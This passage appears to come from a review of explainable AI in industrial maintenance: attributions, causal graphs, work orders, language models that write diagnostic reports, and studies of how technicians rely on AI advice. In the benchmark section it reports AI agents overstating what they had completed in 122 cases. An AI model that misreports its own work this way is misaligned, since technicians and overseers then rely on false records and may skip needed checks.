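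Ordinary Shapley values average over combinations of steps that no wafer could go through, such as forming a pattern without etching. The Albany method uses only the actual order of the steps. It starts with typical values for every measurement, replaces them one at a time with the wafer's own, and credits each measurement with the resulting change in the predicted chance of a defect. The typical values come mainly from wafers that shared processing steps in the same lot. Filling gaps this way raised the share of defective wafers that the model detected from 75% to 80%.

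A plot of the running total shows where a wafer's risk jumps. Miyaguchi and colleagues say only that the jumps suggest potential root causes, which is appropriately cautious. The method respects the order of the steps but does not calculate how an early problem changes later measurements. If a model used only the last of three measurements, as in the gearbox example, the method would still attribute all the risk to that measurement.

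*Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression* (2025), a companion study of 787 wafers by the same team, used the history of processing steps instead of measurements. Two jumps for one defective wafer matched unusually long waits at certain tools, which gives engineers something specific to investigate. But the basic version of the model multiplies each step's contribution by the logarithm of one plus the time since the previous step. A wait of 99 time units therefore counts twice as much as a wait of 9, so long waits tend to produce large jumps whether or not they damage wafers. To find out whether they do, the factory would have to vary the waiting time deliberately and compare defect rates.

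### Drawings, time order and deliberate tests

Plant drawings are often a better source for a causal graph than recorded data. They show which pipes, cables and control loops connect the equipment, so an engineer can rule out many causal links before analyzing any data. *Causal discovery in a complex industrial system* (2023) uses a graph based on experts' knowledge of the design of a neutron research facility in Sweden. *MATERO-RCA* (2026) searches for root causes on an expert-drawn graph of 92 variables and tests this approach on 100 physical events.

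Drawings also show where the plant lacks sensors. On the Tennessee Eastman drawing, an engineer can see that cooling water enters the reactor without passing a temperature sensor, and can then consider "inlet water too warm", a possible cause that could not appear in any attribution. But drawings describe the plant as designed, so they may omit later modifications and do not show leaks or blocked pipes.

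Time order can rule out some explanations, because an effect cannot come before its cause. If the bearing warmed up an hour before the water did, the water did not start the problem. But recorded times can be misleading. In the Tennessee Eastman plant, the composition of the reactor feed is measured every six minutes and each result arrives six minutes late, so a temperature can appear to change first when the composition actually did. The order of alarms is also a poor guide, because a sensitive alarm limit downstream may trip before a looser one upstream. Even when the order of changes is correct, a hidden cause may have affected one sensor sooner than another.

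A deliberate test is the most direct way to separate the remaining causes, because the technician sets a value instead of waiting for it to vary. The two cooling faults from the simulated plant would take only a few checks:

| | Inlet water too warm | Valve sticking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer on the inlet pipe | Above normal | Normal |
| Small change to the valve signal, with automatic control off | Valve follows smoothly | Valve stays still, then jumps |
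| Repair | Restore the cooling-water supply | Free, repair or replace the valve |

The controller has to be off for the valve test because it would otherwise counteract the change. Kennaway points out that in some controlled systems, the lack of a response to an imposed change is itself a sign of a causal connection. If operators warmed the inlet water slightly with the controller on, the valve signal would show the effect, but the reactor temperature might barely move. Operators who looked only at the temperature could wrongly conclude that the water does not matter.

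Faults can serve as unplanned experiments. *Learning Flexible Time-windowed Granger Causality Integrating Heterogeneous Interventional Time Series Data* (2024) treats the Tennessee Eastman disturbances as interventions on unknown variables and combines them with normal recordings to learn the causal graph. This method needs recordings of many faults, but a technician usually has only one alarm. Changing the valve signal on a running reactor can also be dangerous, so the technician should first measure the inlet water temperature with a thermometer. This takes a few minutes and doesn't disturb the process, and a normal reading would rule out warm inlet water at that moment.

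## Turning a diagnosis into advice

A diagnosis helps a technician only once someone has turned it into a work order, which sets out what to do, on which machine and by when. *Prescriptive Maintenance* (Orošnjak, Saretzky and Kedziora, 2025) reviews 61 studies of systems intended to recommend actions as well as predict failures. It finds that predictive models are common, but progress in turning predictions into recommendations remains limited.

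### Two work orders for the same pump

Suppose the model reports outer-ring damage in the motor bearing of the water pump. A poor work order might read:

> Pump 12: AI detected bearing fault (94% confidence). Cause: shaft misalignment. Replace bearing as soon as possible.

The motor has two bearings, and the order does not identify the damaged one. Nobody has measured the alignment, so the stated cause is a guess. The 94% is the classifier's output for one recording. At a plant with few faults, most alarms may be false even when the classifier's outputs are that high. "As soon as possible" leaves the technician to choose between stopping production today and waiting for the next planned stop. If stray current caused the pit, a new bearing will fail in the same way.

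A better order for the same alarm would be:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Machine | Pump 12, motor bearing at the pump end, type 6205 |
| Evidence | E1: envelope peaks at 88 and 177 Hz in two recordings at 1,480 revolutions per minute; calculated outer-ring frequency 88.4 Hz. E2: bearing 6 °C warmer than last month at the same load |
| Candidate failure modes | Pit in the outer ring; less likely, a damaged ball or no fault |
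| Possible causes | Misalignment, dirty grease or stray current; none confirmed |
| Checks, in this order | Repeat the recording with a hand-held sensor. Measure the shaft voltage with the motor running. Stop and lock out the motor, take a grease sample and check the alignment |
| Repair | Replace the bearing if the new recording repeats the peaks and the grease contains steel particles. Correct the cause that the checks find: align the shaft, clean and reseal the housing, or ground the shaft |
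| Deadline | Finish the checks this week; schedule any replacement for the next planned stop. Stop sooner if vibration or temperature reaches the plant's limit |
| Signs that the diagnosis is wrong | No peaks in the hand-held recording, or no damage on the outer ring of the removed bearing |

A good check gives different results for different causes. Another temperature reading would be quick but of little use, because misalignment, dirty grease and stray current can all heat a bearing. A shaft-voltage measurement distinguishes stray current from the other two. Without the last row of the order, a technician who finds a clean outer ring may assume that the damage is too small to see.

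Setting a deadline for a repair usually requires information that the model does not have. Pashami and colleagues give the example of a wind turbine, whose repair depends on spare parts, transport, available staff and the weather. They argue that people have to coordinate such work because software cannot capture the full context.

### Inspect first or replace at once

If faults occur in 10 of 1,000 machine-weeks, a model that detects 90% of them and raises a false alarm in 5% of the 990 healthy weeks will produce 9 real alarms and about 50 false ones. Only about 15% of its alarms will be real.

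If a replacement costs 8,000 and an inspection costs 500, the two policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Inspections | Replacements | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace after every alarm | 0 | 58.5 × 8,000 = 468,000 | 468,000 |
| Inspect, then replace if damaged | 58.5 × 500 = 29,250 | 9 × 8,000 = 72,000 | 101,250 |

Inspecting first is far cheaper. Skipping the inspection would save money only if more than 93.75% of alarms were real, which would bring the expected cost of a needless replacement below 500.

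The table assumes that inspections are always right. Suppose the hand-held recording shows the peaks again for 90% of damaged bearings and 10% of healthy ones. About 8 real alarms and 5 false ones would remain, so 62% would be real. If the grease sample has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the recording's, requiring both tests to indicate damage raises the share to 94%, which is roughly the break-even point. The better work order therefore requires both tests.

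Requiring both results also rejects 19% of the real faults. If the 500 covers both checks, inspecting first still costs less than replacing at once, unless each missed fault costs more than about 212,000 on top of the cost of a planned replacement. Because a rejected alarm may still be a real fault, it should lead to another recording a few days later.

The answer changes when a failure could injure someone. A 15% chance of a real fault is too high for people to keep working beside the machine while a laboratory analyses the grease, so the plant should stop the machine before inspecting it. It should also replace the bearing if either check is positive. This rule misses only 1% of the faults that raised an alarm, but it leads to about nine needless replacements, which cost 75,000 in total. One of the ten faults never raised an alarm, so the machine also needs protection that does not depend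 on the model, such as guards and an automatic shutdown.

### Tables, trees, rules and graphs

Training data rarely connect a failure mode to a repair. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined a catalogue of 135 public industrial data sets. Only 53 mention failure modes, usually just one or two each, and only one includes work orders or other operational context. Engineers have to supply the missing knowledge, which they can write down in several ways.

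A failure-mode-and-effects table lists the ways each part can fail, with the causes, effects and means of detection. For the pump, one row might list a pitted outer ring, with misalignment as the cause, knocking at the outer-ring frequency as the effect and an alignment check as the means of detection. The table includes only the failures that its makers thought of. Many teams also rate each failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the ratings to rank the risks. This can rank a lethal failure rated 10, 2 and 2 (40 points) below a nuisance rated 4, 4 and 4 (64 points).

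A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works down to the combinations of failures that could produce it. If a plant loses its cooling water only when both the main pump and the standby pump fail, and each has a 2% chance of failing in a given month, the chance that both fail is 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. That figure assumes the pumps fail independently. If technicians grease both pumps from the same contaminated drum, the true chance could be close to 2%.

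Rules connect conditions to actions, such as "if the envelope has a peak at the outer-ring frequency and the shaft voltage is high, ground the shaft and replace the bearing". They are easy to check but unreliable near their limits. A rule with a limit of 7 mm/s treats readings of 6.9 and 7.1 as different conditions, although the difference may be measurement error. Fuzzy logic makes this boundary gradual by allowing a reading to be partly "high". Hamilton and Ali write that collecting expert knowledge for such rules is difficult and prone to bias.

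Even when a rule is correct, the technician may not know which action to take. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 118 rules that engineers refined over several years for boilers, chillers and other equipment. Each rule comes with possible actions for the technician, such as checking for a blocked valve or a slipping belt, but only some may fit the condition that triggered the alert.

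A knowledge graph stores these facts as links, for example from pump 12 to its bearing, from the bearing to pitting, and from pitting to the vibration sensor that can detect it. An engineer can then search for every pump with the same type of bearing and a history of stray-current damage. The search needs accurate links, but *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou et al., 2026) reports that sensor names are inconsistent and that the links between sensors and the parts in a maintenance database are often partial or ambiguous. If a graph connects a sensor to the wrong pump, the result will be wrong even though an engineer can trace the links behind it.

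### Joining written knowledge to a neural network

In the simplest combination, the network diagnoses a failure mode, and the system looks up the checks and repairs for it in a separate table. Engineers can correct the table without retraining the network. But if the diagnosis is wrong, the technician gets the checks and repairs for the wrong failure mode.

Neuro-symbolic systems go further by making rules part of the network's training or reasoning. One such rule could be "outer-ring damage implies a peak at the outer-ring frequency". If the network gives damage a probability of 0.9 but the peak only 0.2, one common form of soft logic scores the violation as 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Training can penalize violations alongside prediction errors. Hamilton and Ali point out that engineers can also use the rules as tests, because a violation means there is either a bug or a conflict between the data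 and expert knowledge. The system can also record which rules, facts and sensor patterns led to a decision.

A rule that is usually right can still make the network worse. Here, a strong penalty would train it to ignore damaged bearings that lack a clear peak. Hamilton and Ali also point out that hybrid systems in general are more complex, require expertise in several kinds of modelling, and have parts that can be difficult to combine.

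### Language models as report writers

Language models can read manuals and free-text work orders, which most fault classifiers cannot. O'Donncha and colleagues describe an IBM system that uses this ability within strict limits. Ordinary software first summarizes the meter readings, finds recurring problems in the work orders and matches them to a failure-mode table. A language model then writes an assessment and recommendations from these results. Separate rules check whether the model chose the right overall category (normal, needs attention or not enough data).

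The team used the system on about 1,500 assets at 14 sites, and a substantial share fell into the "not enough data" category. This is useful because a forced diagnosis would have hidden the gaps in the data. When the model had only work orders and basic asset information, including the category rules in the prompt raised its agreement with the rule-based check from 68% to 89%. Another language model judged fewer than 1% of the statements to be unsupported. These figures measure consistency with the rules and the evidence, not whether the recommended repairs worked.

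The main benefit so far is speed. Practitioners told the IBM team that reviewing one asset by hand takes 20 to 30 minutes. The system produces its summary in 15 to 30 seconds, although a person still has to check it. *Deployed AI Agents for Industrial Asset Management* (Zhou, Patel and Bhattacharyya, 2026) describes another deployed system, which analyses events and work orders. Site engineers reported that it made diagnostics 25% to 40% faster.

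### The tool-wear study

The milling study by Chen and colleagues (2026) is a detailed test of how to keep such reports faithful to the evidence. Its classifier uses ten vibration features from seven successive cutting passes to grade a tool's wear as incipient, normal or severe. For each prediction, ordinary software assembles an evidence record containing:

- the predicted grade and the classifier's confidence
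- attributions for the five most influential features, from a form of occlusion that replaces each feature with its training average
- each feature's trend over the seven passes, as the change from first to last and the slope of a fitted line
- the prediction of a second model, a random forest
- a review flag, which the software raises if confidence is below 85% or the two models disagree

The software also sets an action code: "review now" whenever the flag is set, "replace" for severe wear without a flag, and "continue" otherwise. The language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, writes the report but cannot access the raw vibration data or change the action code.

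Chen and colleagues generated reports for 552 evidence records in several ways. A script compared every number and every statement about trends, features and wear with the record:

| Input and method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Grade and confidence only, one-sentence prompt | 228 of 349 readable reports contained unsupported claims about features or trends |
| Full record, minimal prompt | 0 of 552 reports passed every check |
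| Full record, detailed prompt with fixed facts | 550 of 552 passed |
| Basic template without a language model | 552 of 552 passed |

Every report written with the minimal prompt failed because that prompt did not ask for the action code, but 126 of them passed all the other checks. With the detailed prompt, the two failures were reports that the script could not read. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed in 543 cases and Qwen3.8-Max in 551, and most of their failures were timeouts. Across all three models, the script found one factual error in the reports written with the detailed prompt.

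Three machining engineers, each with more than ten years' experience, then rated reports for 100 of the records on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced each report. Some of the reports came from an enhanced template, which groups features by whether they support the prediction, describes each trend as sustained or reversing, and matches the urgency of its wording to the action code.

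| Average rating | Basic template | Enhanced template | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shows what to do next | 3.12 | 3.82 | 4.03 |
| Overall quality | 3.06 | 3.67 | 4.10 |
| Clarity | 3.18 | 3.77 | 4.16 |
| Confidence in deciding | 2.98 | 3.58 | 3.92 |

The enhanced template achieved 59% to 77% of the language model's improvement over the basic template, so most of the benefit came from organizing the evidence, which a plant can do without a language model. The enhanced template also takes less than a hundredth of a second, while the language model takes about ten seconds. The language model was better at relating pieces of evidence to each other. After the 18th pass of one tool, for example, the classifier chose "incipient" with only 55% confidence, and three of the five main features counted against that grade. The language model's report connected this conflict to trends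 that had reversed during the seven passes and recommended measuring the wear.

The ratings show how useful the engineers found the reports, but not whether the reports would improve their decisions. The engineers did not know the tools' true wear, and a report can match its record perfectly even when the record is wrong. In one case from a second data set, the classifier graded normal wear as severe, and all the top features supported the wrong grade. The case was flagged for review, so the report called for manual verification.

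On the main data, the classifier made 10 errors in 920 predictions. The flag caught 9 of them, but it also marked 31 correct predictions. The training data, however, included passes from the same tools. The classifier did far worse on unfamiliar tools, so many faithful reports about them would give the wrong grade.

### Causes that nobody measured

Language models learn from text in which bearing damage often appears alongside misalignment, so they can easily add misalignment as the cause. Given E1 and E2 from the pump's work order, a model might write, "Misalignment has overloaded the motor bearing and damaged its outer ring." This is plausible and reads better than a list of possibilities, but neither E1 nor E2 concerns alignment.

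Requiring evidence for every statement makes the addition visible:

| Statement | Evidence | What to do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The outer ring is probably damaged | E1 | Keep |
| The bearing is overheating | E2 shows only a rise of 6 °C | Replace with the measured rise |
| Misalignment caused the damage | None | Move to the list of causes to check |

Software can delete any statement that lacks a reference, but checking whether the evidence supports a statement is harder. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, Klymenko (2026) measured how much simple checks let through. Detectors first attribute an unusual reading to the process, a faulty instrument or corrupted data, or leave the cause undetermined. A language model then explains the result. Software accepts the explanation only if it names the same cause, uses only numbers found in the evidence,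 recommends a check that fits the cause, and meets three further rules on format, length and contradictions. Otherwise the operator receives a fixed template.

Four small models that run on local hardware produced 1,300 explanations of simulated incidents, and 1,296 passed. Klymenko rated 50 of the accepted explanations and found 4 unfaithful. Three of these described growing noise as a constant bias. Two other explanations misreported the 40 seconds between the first alarm and the decision as the time a sensor had been stuck. The rule accepted this number because it appeared in the evidence.

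The rules also do not correct a wrong diagnosis. The detectors were wrong in 26 of the 260 incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents repeated the wrong cause. When the models made the diagnosis themselves, they identified the cause in 47% to 59% of incidents from the same evidence and in 5% to 41% from raw readings, compared with 90% for the detectors. Larger and newer models may do better, but the comparison supports keeping the diagnosis separate from writing the explanation.

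### How well language models diagnose

Researchers have also tested language models that take a larger part in the diagnosis. Patel and colleagues built AssetOpsBench to test agents (language models that can use software tools) on 141 requests about chillers and air handlers in a data centre. One request is for a forecast of a chiller's energy use when its recent power readings are all zero, and the agent should conclude that the data are insufficient. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had the best score, 65%. Two smaller models completed only 2 and 7 of the 36 work-order tasks. The team also found 122 cases in which agents overstated what they had completed. In a maintenance log, such an overstatement could lead the next technician to skip a check.

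Better access to data raised GPT-4's score on 139 of the requests from 65% to 82–83%. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026), GPT-4 wrote queries for a knowledge graph instead of working through documents. A version without a language model reached 99%, but the researchers had written its procedures for this benchmark, and 53 of the answers did not come from a graph query.

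Another version let a language model add facts the graph lacked, each labeled with its origin. This version answered 82% of 88 questions about the failure modes of equipment missing from the graph. The label should stay with the fact in a work order, because otherwise a technician could mistake the model's suggestion for a plant record.

Newer benchmarks test other parts of the work. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 39 tools for tasks such as predicting remaining life. The best combination of model and agent software completed 80.8% of 99 scenarios, and most of the remaining errors came from coordinating the tools and using them in the right order. *FailureSensorIQ* has 2,667 single-answer questions about which sensor can detect a given failure mode, or which failure mode a given sensor can detect, according to *Transduction is All You Need for Structured Data Workflows*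 (2025). *FailureSensorIQ* (2025) acknowledges that it tests static knowledge and does not cover how readings change as a fault develops. A model could correctly answer that vibration reveals bearing damage but fail to recognize the damage in a recording.

DiagnosticIQ tests the task closest to writing a work order. A model is given a description of a machine and the condition that triggered a rule, and must choose the right action. The best model scored 73.6%, while nine practitioners averaged 45.0%. But when De Silva and colleagues inverted the condition, so that the original action was no longer correct, the best model still chose it 63% of the time. It may have learned to match each type of alarm with its usual repair without checking the reading. Engineers can run the same test on their own system by changing "shaft voltage high" to "shaft voltage normal" and checking whether the advice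 to ground the shaft disappears.

A language model can also make a good diagnostic tool less useful. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* gave seven recent models summaries of 150 simulated runs of the Tennessee Eastman plant, together with the diagnosis of a conventional classifier:

| Source of the diagnosis | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Language models alone | 64.7% |
| Language models with the classifier's diagnosis | 77.4% |
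| Classifier alone | 83.3% |
| Best possible choice between the two separate diagnoses | 92.8% |

The classifier helped the models, but a technician would have done better on average by following the classifier alone than the combined diagnosis. The models' most common error was to reject a correct diagnosis from the classifier, which they did in 140 of the 295 cases where only the classifier was right. They switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in 15 of the 99 cases where only the language model was right. Results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the classifier's corrections, while Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of them but kept only a quarter of its own correct diagnoses when the classifier was wrong.

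Telling the models to weigh both sources without automatically deferring to either did not help. Average accuracy was 76.1%, and the models rejected even more of the classifier's corrections. The study deliberately used a classifier that made enough errors to test, so the gap between the classifier and the combined system may differ elsewhere. A plant can measure its own gap by scoring both on the same past faults. If the classifier does better, the work order should use the classifier's diagnosis, and a disagreement with the language model can prompt an extra inspection.

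## How explanations change technicians' decisions

The same explanation can help some technicians and mislead others, depending on their experience and expertise. An October 2025 study from the University of Warwick examined how people with different backgrounds used explanations of bearing diagnoses. People with long experience and expert knowledge understood the explanations but relied on them less. The explanations more easily misled people who had experience but little expertise. People with expertise but little experience trusted the explanations but used them poorly.

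Understanding an explanation, trusting it and using it well are therefore separate things. For example, a technician who has changed hundreds of pump bearings but never studied vibration might accept a heatmap because they already thought a bad bearing was likely. A new graduate might understand the highlighted frequency but not think to ask whether somebody had recently worked on the shaft. The experts' lower reliance on the diagnoses is sensible if those diagnoses are often wrong.

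### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. The share of advice that people follow can't distinguish the two. A technician who acts on 90% of alarms could be right every time or wrong every time, depending on whether the ignored 10% were the only false alarms or the only real ones.

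Researchers therefore record a person's decision before and after the advice. They then look only at the cases in which either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both, and calculate two measures of appropriate reliance:

RAIR (relative positive AI reliance) = errors corrected after good advice / all initial errors followed by good advice

RSR (relative positive self-reliance) = right answers kept despite bad advice / all initial right answers followed by bad advice

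Suppose a technician corrects 16 of 20 initial errors after correct advice but keeps only 6 of 20 initially right answers after wrong advice. The RAIR is 80% and the RSR is 30%. This technician usually benefits from correct advice but is also usually misled by wrong advice. Someone who always followed the AI would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who always ignored it would have the reverse.

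Whether the technician gains from the advice depends on how often it is good:

| Initial errors followed by good advice | Right answers followed by bad advice | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 10 | 24 | 7 | +17 |
| 20 | 20 | 16 | 14 | +2 |
| 10 | 30 | 8 | 21 | −13 |

Neither measure counts cases where the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer. For example, if both attribute a noise from the coupling to the bearing, the technician replaces a healthy bearing.

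### A dashboard and a chat assistant

Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, used both measures in an experiment on cyberattacks against drones. As in the review of machine alarms, people had to judge an AI's verdict from many technical readings. The 57 participants all had some experience with AI or machine learning. Each reviewed the same 20 alerts, of which the AI got 14 right and 6 wrong. The researchers chose the alerts so that the AI's stated confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

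One group saw only the verdict. Another had a dashboard with SHAP scores, counterfactuals and a tool for altering the readings to see how the verdict changed. The third could question a language model that answered using the same explanation methods.

| Average per participant | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| RAIR | 35% | 50% | 48% |
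| RSR | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation made people more accurate, but mainly by making them agree with an AI that was usually right. Following the AI every time would have produced 70% correct decisions, compared with 74% for the dashboard group and 71% for the chat group. When chat users started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer almost nine times out of ten.

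The RSR figures are imprecise because each person saw only six wrong verdicts, and the measure counts only those where the person's first answer was right. The statistical tests also compare all three groups together, so they don't establish that the chat was worse than the dashboard. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the language model's fluent answers made uncertainty harder to notice, while the dashboard's raw data encouraged people to look at the evidence. *Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* found little empirical research on generative AI in maintenance systems of this kind, so the effect of a chat assistant on a repair team is largely unknown.

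### Trust in a questionnaire and reliance at work

Researchers usually measure trust, which is an attitude, with a questionnaire, but they can observe reliance because it is behaviour. In the drone experiment, the average trust rating was 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the chat, although RSR was 29% for one and 11% for the other. A company that had only surveyed its staff would have found that they trusted the two equally and considered the chat slightly more useful, but it would have missed the difference in how they handled wrong verdicts.

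People can also feel better informed while performing worse. Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, cite an experiment by Adhikari and colleagues in which participants performed worse with any explanatory information than with none, but reported understanding the system better as they received more. People's ratings of their own understanding therefore can't replace testing their decisions on cases with known answers.

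### Feature weights and rules for a hydraulic system

Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe ran such a test at the University of Toronto with 24 chemical engineering students, ten of whom had worked in process operations. The students judged whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, had a minor fault or had failed. A decision aid gave an estimate each time. In different blocks of trials, the screen also showed the weight of each sensor feature, the if-then rules behind the estimate, both or neither.

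Each student completed 48 trials, and the aid was wrong in eight of them. It used the wrong features in four and gave features the wrong weights in the other four, for example by relying heavily on a value so close to its threshold that measurement noise could have pushed it across. An explanation should have helped students notice both kinds of error.

None of the displays had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, reliance, trust, confidence, workload or response time. The feature weights came closest, with the odds of a correct estimate about 50% higher, a difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

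The lack of a significant effect is only weak evidence that explanations don't help with such tasks. Each student saw each display with wrong advice only twice, or 48 times across all students, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement in how often students rejected wrong advice. The students had also learned to work out the answer themselves by reading five values, comparing them with thresholds and averaging the resulting probabilities, and anyone who did this correctly didn't need the explanation.

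### A fault tree, an AI aid and no aid

*Evaluating Technicians’ Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance* (2024) describes an experiment at Pennsylvania State University with a model of a machine tool's door-sensor circuit. Using a multimeter, 45 students without relevant experience had to find and replace the four faulty parts among the circuit's nine. Fifteen used a fault tree, which led them through the parts in a fixed logical order. Another 15 used an "AI" aid that listed the probability that each part had failed. The last 15, recruited later, had no aid.

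| Result | Fault tree | AI aid | No aid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time | 477 s | 563 s | 390 s |
| Average number of parts checked | 8.2 | 8.1 | 6.6 |
| Unnecessary replacements, whole group | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Workload rating | 6.4 | 8.6 | 7.1 |

The unaided group was the fastest and checked the fewest parts. The differences in workload and unnecessary replacements were small enough to be due to chance.

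The AI aid contained no real diagnosis, so the results don't show that AI slows technicians down. The researchers assigned its probabilities at random, but ensured that anyone who followed them would finish after eight checks. Someone who tests nine parts in random order also needs eight checks on average to find four faulty ones. Following the fault tree took eight as well, so neither aid saved any checks compared with guessing. The experiment therefore measured the extra time people spend consulting an aid that doesn't help them. Unaided participants didn't spend that time and could follow their own ideas about the circuit, which may be why they needed fewer than eight checks on average.

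The AI aid was 86 seconds slower than the fault tree, partly because its screen required extra steps. These steps took an estimated 2.65 seconds per check, or about 21 of the 86 seconds. After the researchers adjusted for them, the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant.

### Nine maintenance experts from mines

*Development and Usability Evaluation of VulcanH, a CMMS Prototype* (Robatto Simard, Gamache and Doyon-Poulin, 2024) reports a trial in which nine maintenance experts from five mines in eastern Canada used software for planning the upkeep of underground vehicles. They chose three loaders to service in the coming week, ranked the work orders for each and scheduled the machines on a calendar. They did this once with ordinary preventive maintenance data and once with predictions of each machine's remaining life.

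The experts averaged 4.83 out of 7 on a questionnaire about their willingness to rely on the predictions. In the task, seven of the nine based their decisions on the software's suggestions without questioning them. Yet many strongly agreed that they wanted a good way to monitor the system's decisions. The researchers suspect that the high confidence scores, the complex task and the lack of background information contributed to this unquestioning behaviour. A planner in a real mine would also know about staff, costs and spare parts, and might have more reason to object to the suggestions.

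The experts then ranked four ways of presenting a prediction. The first gave only the remaining life in engine hours. The second added a confidence interval, the third a plain-English description with a suggested action, and the fourth a graph of the likely failure time with a maintenance timeline. The researchers had expected the third version to win, but six of the nine experts ranked the fourth first. Two found the graph hard to understand, and the participants who weren't supervisors preferred the version without it. A planner comparing several machines may need a probability curve, while someone assigned to one repair may mainly need the deadline and the reason for it.

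These rankings show only which versions the experts preferred. The experts had used only the version with a confidence interval during the task, so the study can't show whether the graph would lead to better schedules. All four versions also explain when a machine may fail but not why.

### Heatmaps on circuit boards and chest X-rays

The best evidence that explanations help comes from a Siemens electronics factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked factory workers to inspect 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. The final sample was 48 workers with an average of almost 14 years' experience. All of them saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly assigned group also saw a heatmap that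 marked the suspected defect.

| Result | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on defective and faultless boards. Workers took about five seconds per picture with or without the heatmap, so the improvement took no extra time.

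Most of the benefit came from reducing under-reliance. Judging by its scores, the AI was wrong on only about 5 of the 200 pictures. Without a heatmap, a typical worker rejected about 13 correct predictions and accepted fewer than one wrong prediction. With a heatmap, the number of correct predictions rejected fell to about 3. Heatmaps also helped workers catch the AI's errors, but this affected very few pictures, and workers with heatmaps did only slightly better on average than the AI alone.

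Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. The radiologists followed more of the AI's correct predictions (82.1% instead of 72.4%) but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% instead of 57.7%). The researchers attribute the benefits of explanations to people both following more correct predictions and overruling more wrong ones, which fits the factory results but not the radiologists'. The heatmaps made the radiologists more likely to accept the AI's predictions, whether right or wrong, and their accuracy rose overall because the AI was right on about 45 of the 50 images.

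### Why the results differ

Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, note that studies have reached inconsistent findings even about explanations with properties that researchers widely regard as helpful, such as presenting only the main reasons. They point to differences between individuals, in how people think and in the social setting. The tasks in the four experiments with known right answers also differed in ways that probably mattered:

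| Task | How a person could check the explanation | Wrong advice | Effect of explanations on handling wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit boards (Senoner and colleagues) | Look at the marked spot and compare it with a good board | About 2.5% | Overruled more often |
| Chest X-rays (Senoner and colleagues) | Look at the marked spot, but lesions are hard to recognize | About 10% | Overruled less often |
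| Hydraulic parts (Rajabiyazdi and colleagues) | Repeat the calculation from five readings | 17% | No significant effect |
| Drone alerts (Nguyen and colleagues) | Interpret many network and flight readings | 30% | Right answers kept less often |

The most important difference is probably whether the explanation can be verified. A worker can see at a glance whether a heatmap marks a missing capacitor or just a speck of dust, and so whether the AI is right. With a vibration heatmap, the technician can check a highlighted frequency against the bearing's calculated fault frequency, but has to open the machine to see a pit in the bearing. The Siemens result therefore applies most directly to visible faults, such as leaks, frayed belts and hot spots in thermal images.

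The difficulty of the task affects whether technicians check the AI's advice. At Siemens, checking a marked spot took less time than searching a whole board, but in the hydraulic experiment, checking the explanation took nearly as much work as solving the problem without it. When checking takes that much work, a busy technician may accept or ignore the advice without checking it, and the explanation then has little effect on the quality of the decision.

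Whether agreeing with the AI more often helps or harms depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the X-ray experiment, heatmaps increased the acceptance of correct predictions by 9.7 percentage points and reduced the rejection of wrong ones by 6.9 points. If 90 of 100 predictions are correct, that means about nine more correct decisions and one more error. If only 15 of 100 machine alarms are real, as in the pump example with rare faults, the same changes would mean one or two more correct decisions and six more errors. Technicians would probably grow suspicious of a system that was wrong so often, but the calculation shows why explanations that help in one setting can do harm in another.

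Seeing bad explanations may also make people trust good ones less. Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which explanations improved accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, possibly because participants had also seen deliberately biased ones.

### How an explanation leads to the wrong repair

A plausible heatmap can accompany a wrong alarm. Suppose vapour bubbles collapsing inside the water pump make the housing resonate at 3,000 Hz, in the band where the model learned to recognize outer-ring damage. The model reports a damaged bearing, and the heatmap highlights 3,000 Hz. The map may be faithful to the model, since the model did use that band. An analyst who expects bearing damage to appear there will find the alarm more convincing because of the map. If somebody computed the envelope spectrum, the lack of a peak at the outer-ring frequency would reveal the problem.

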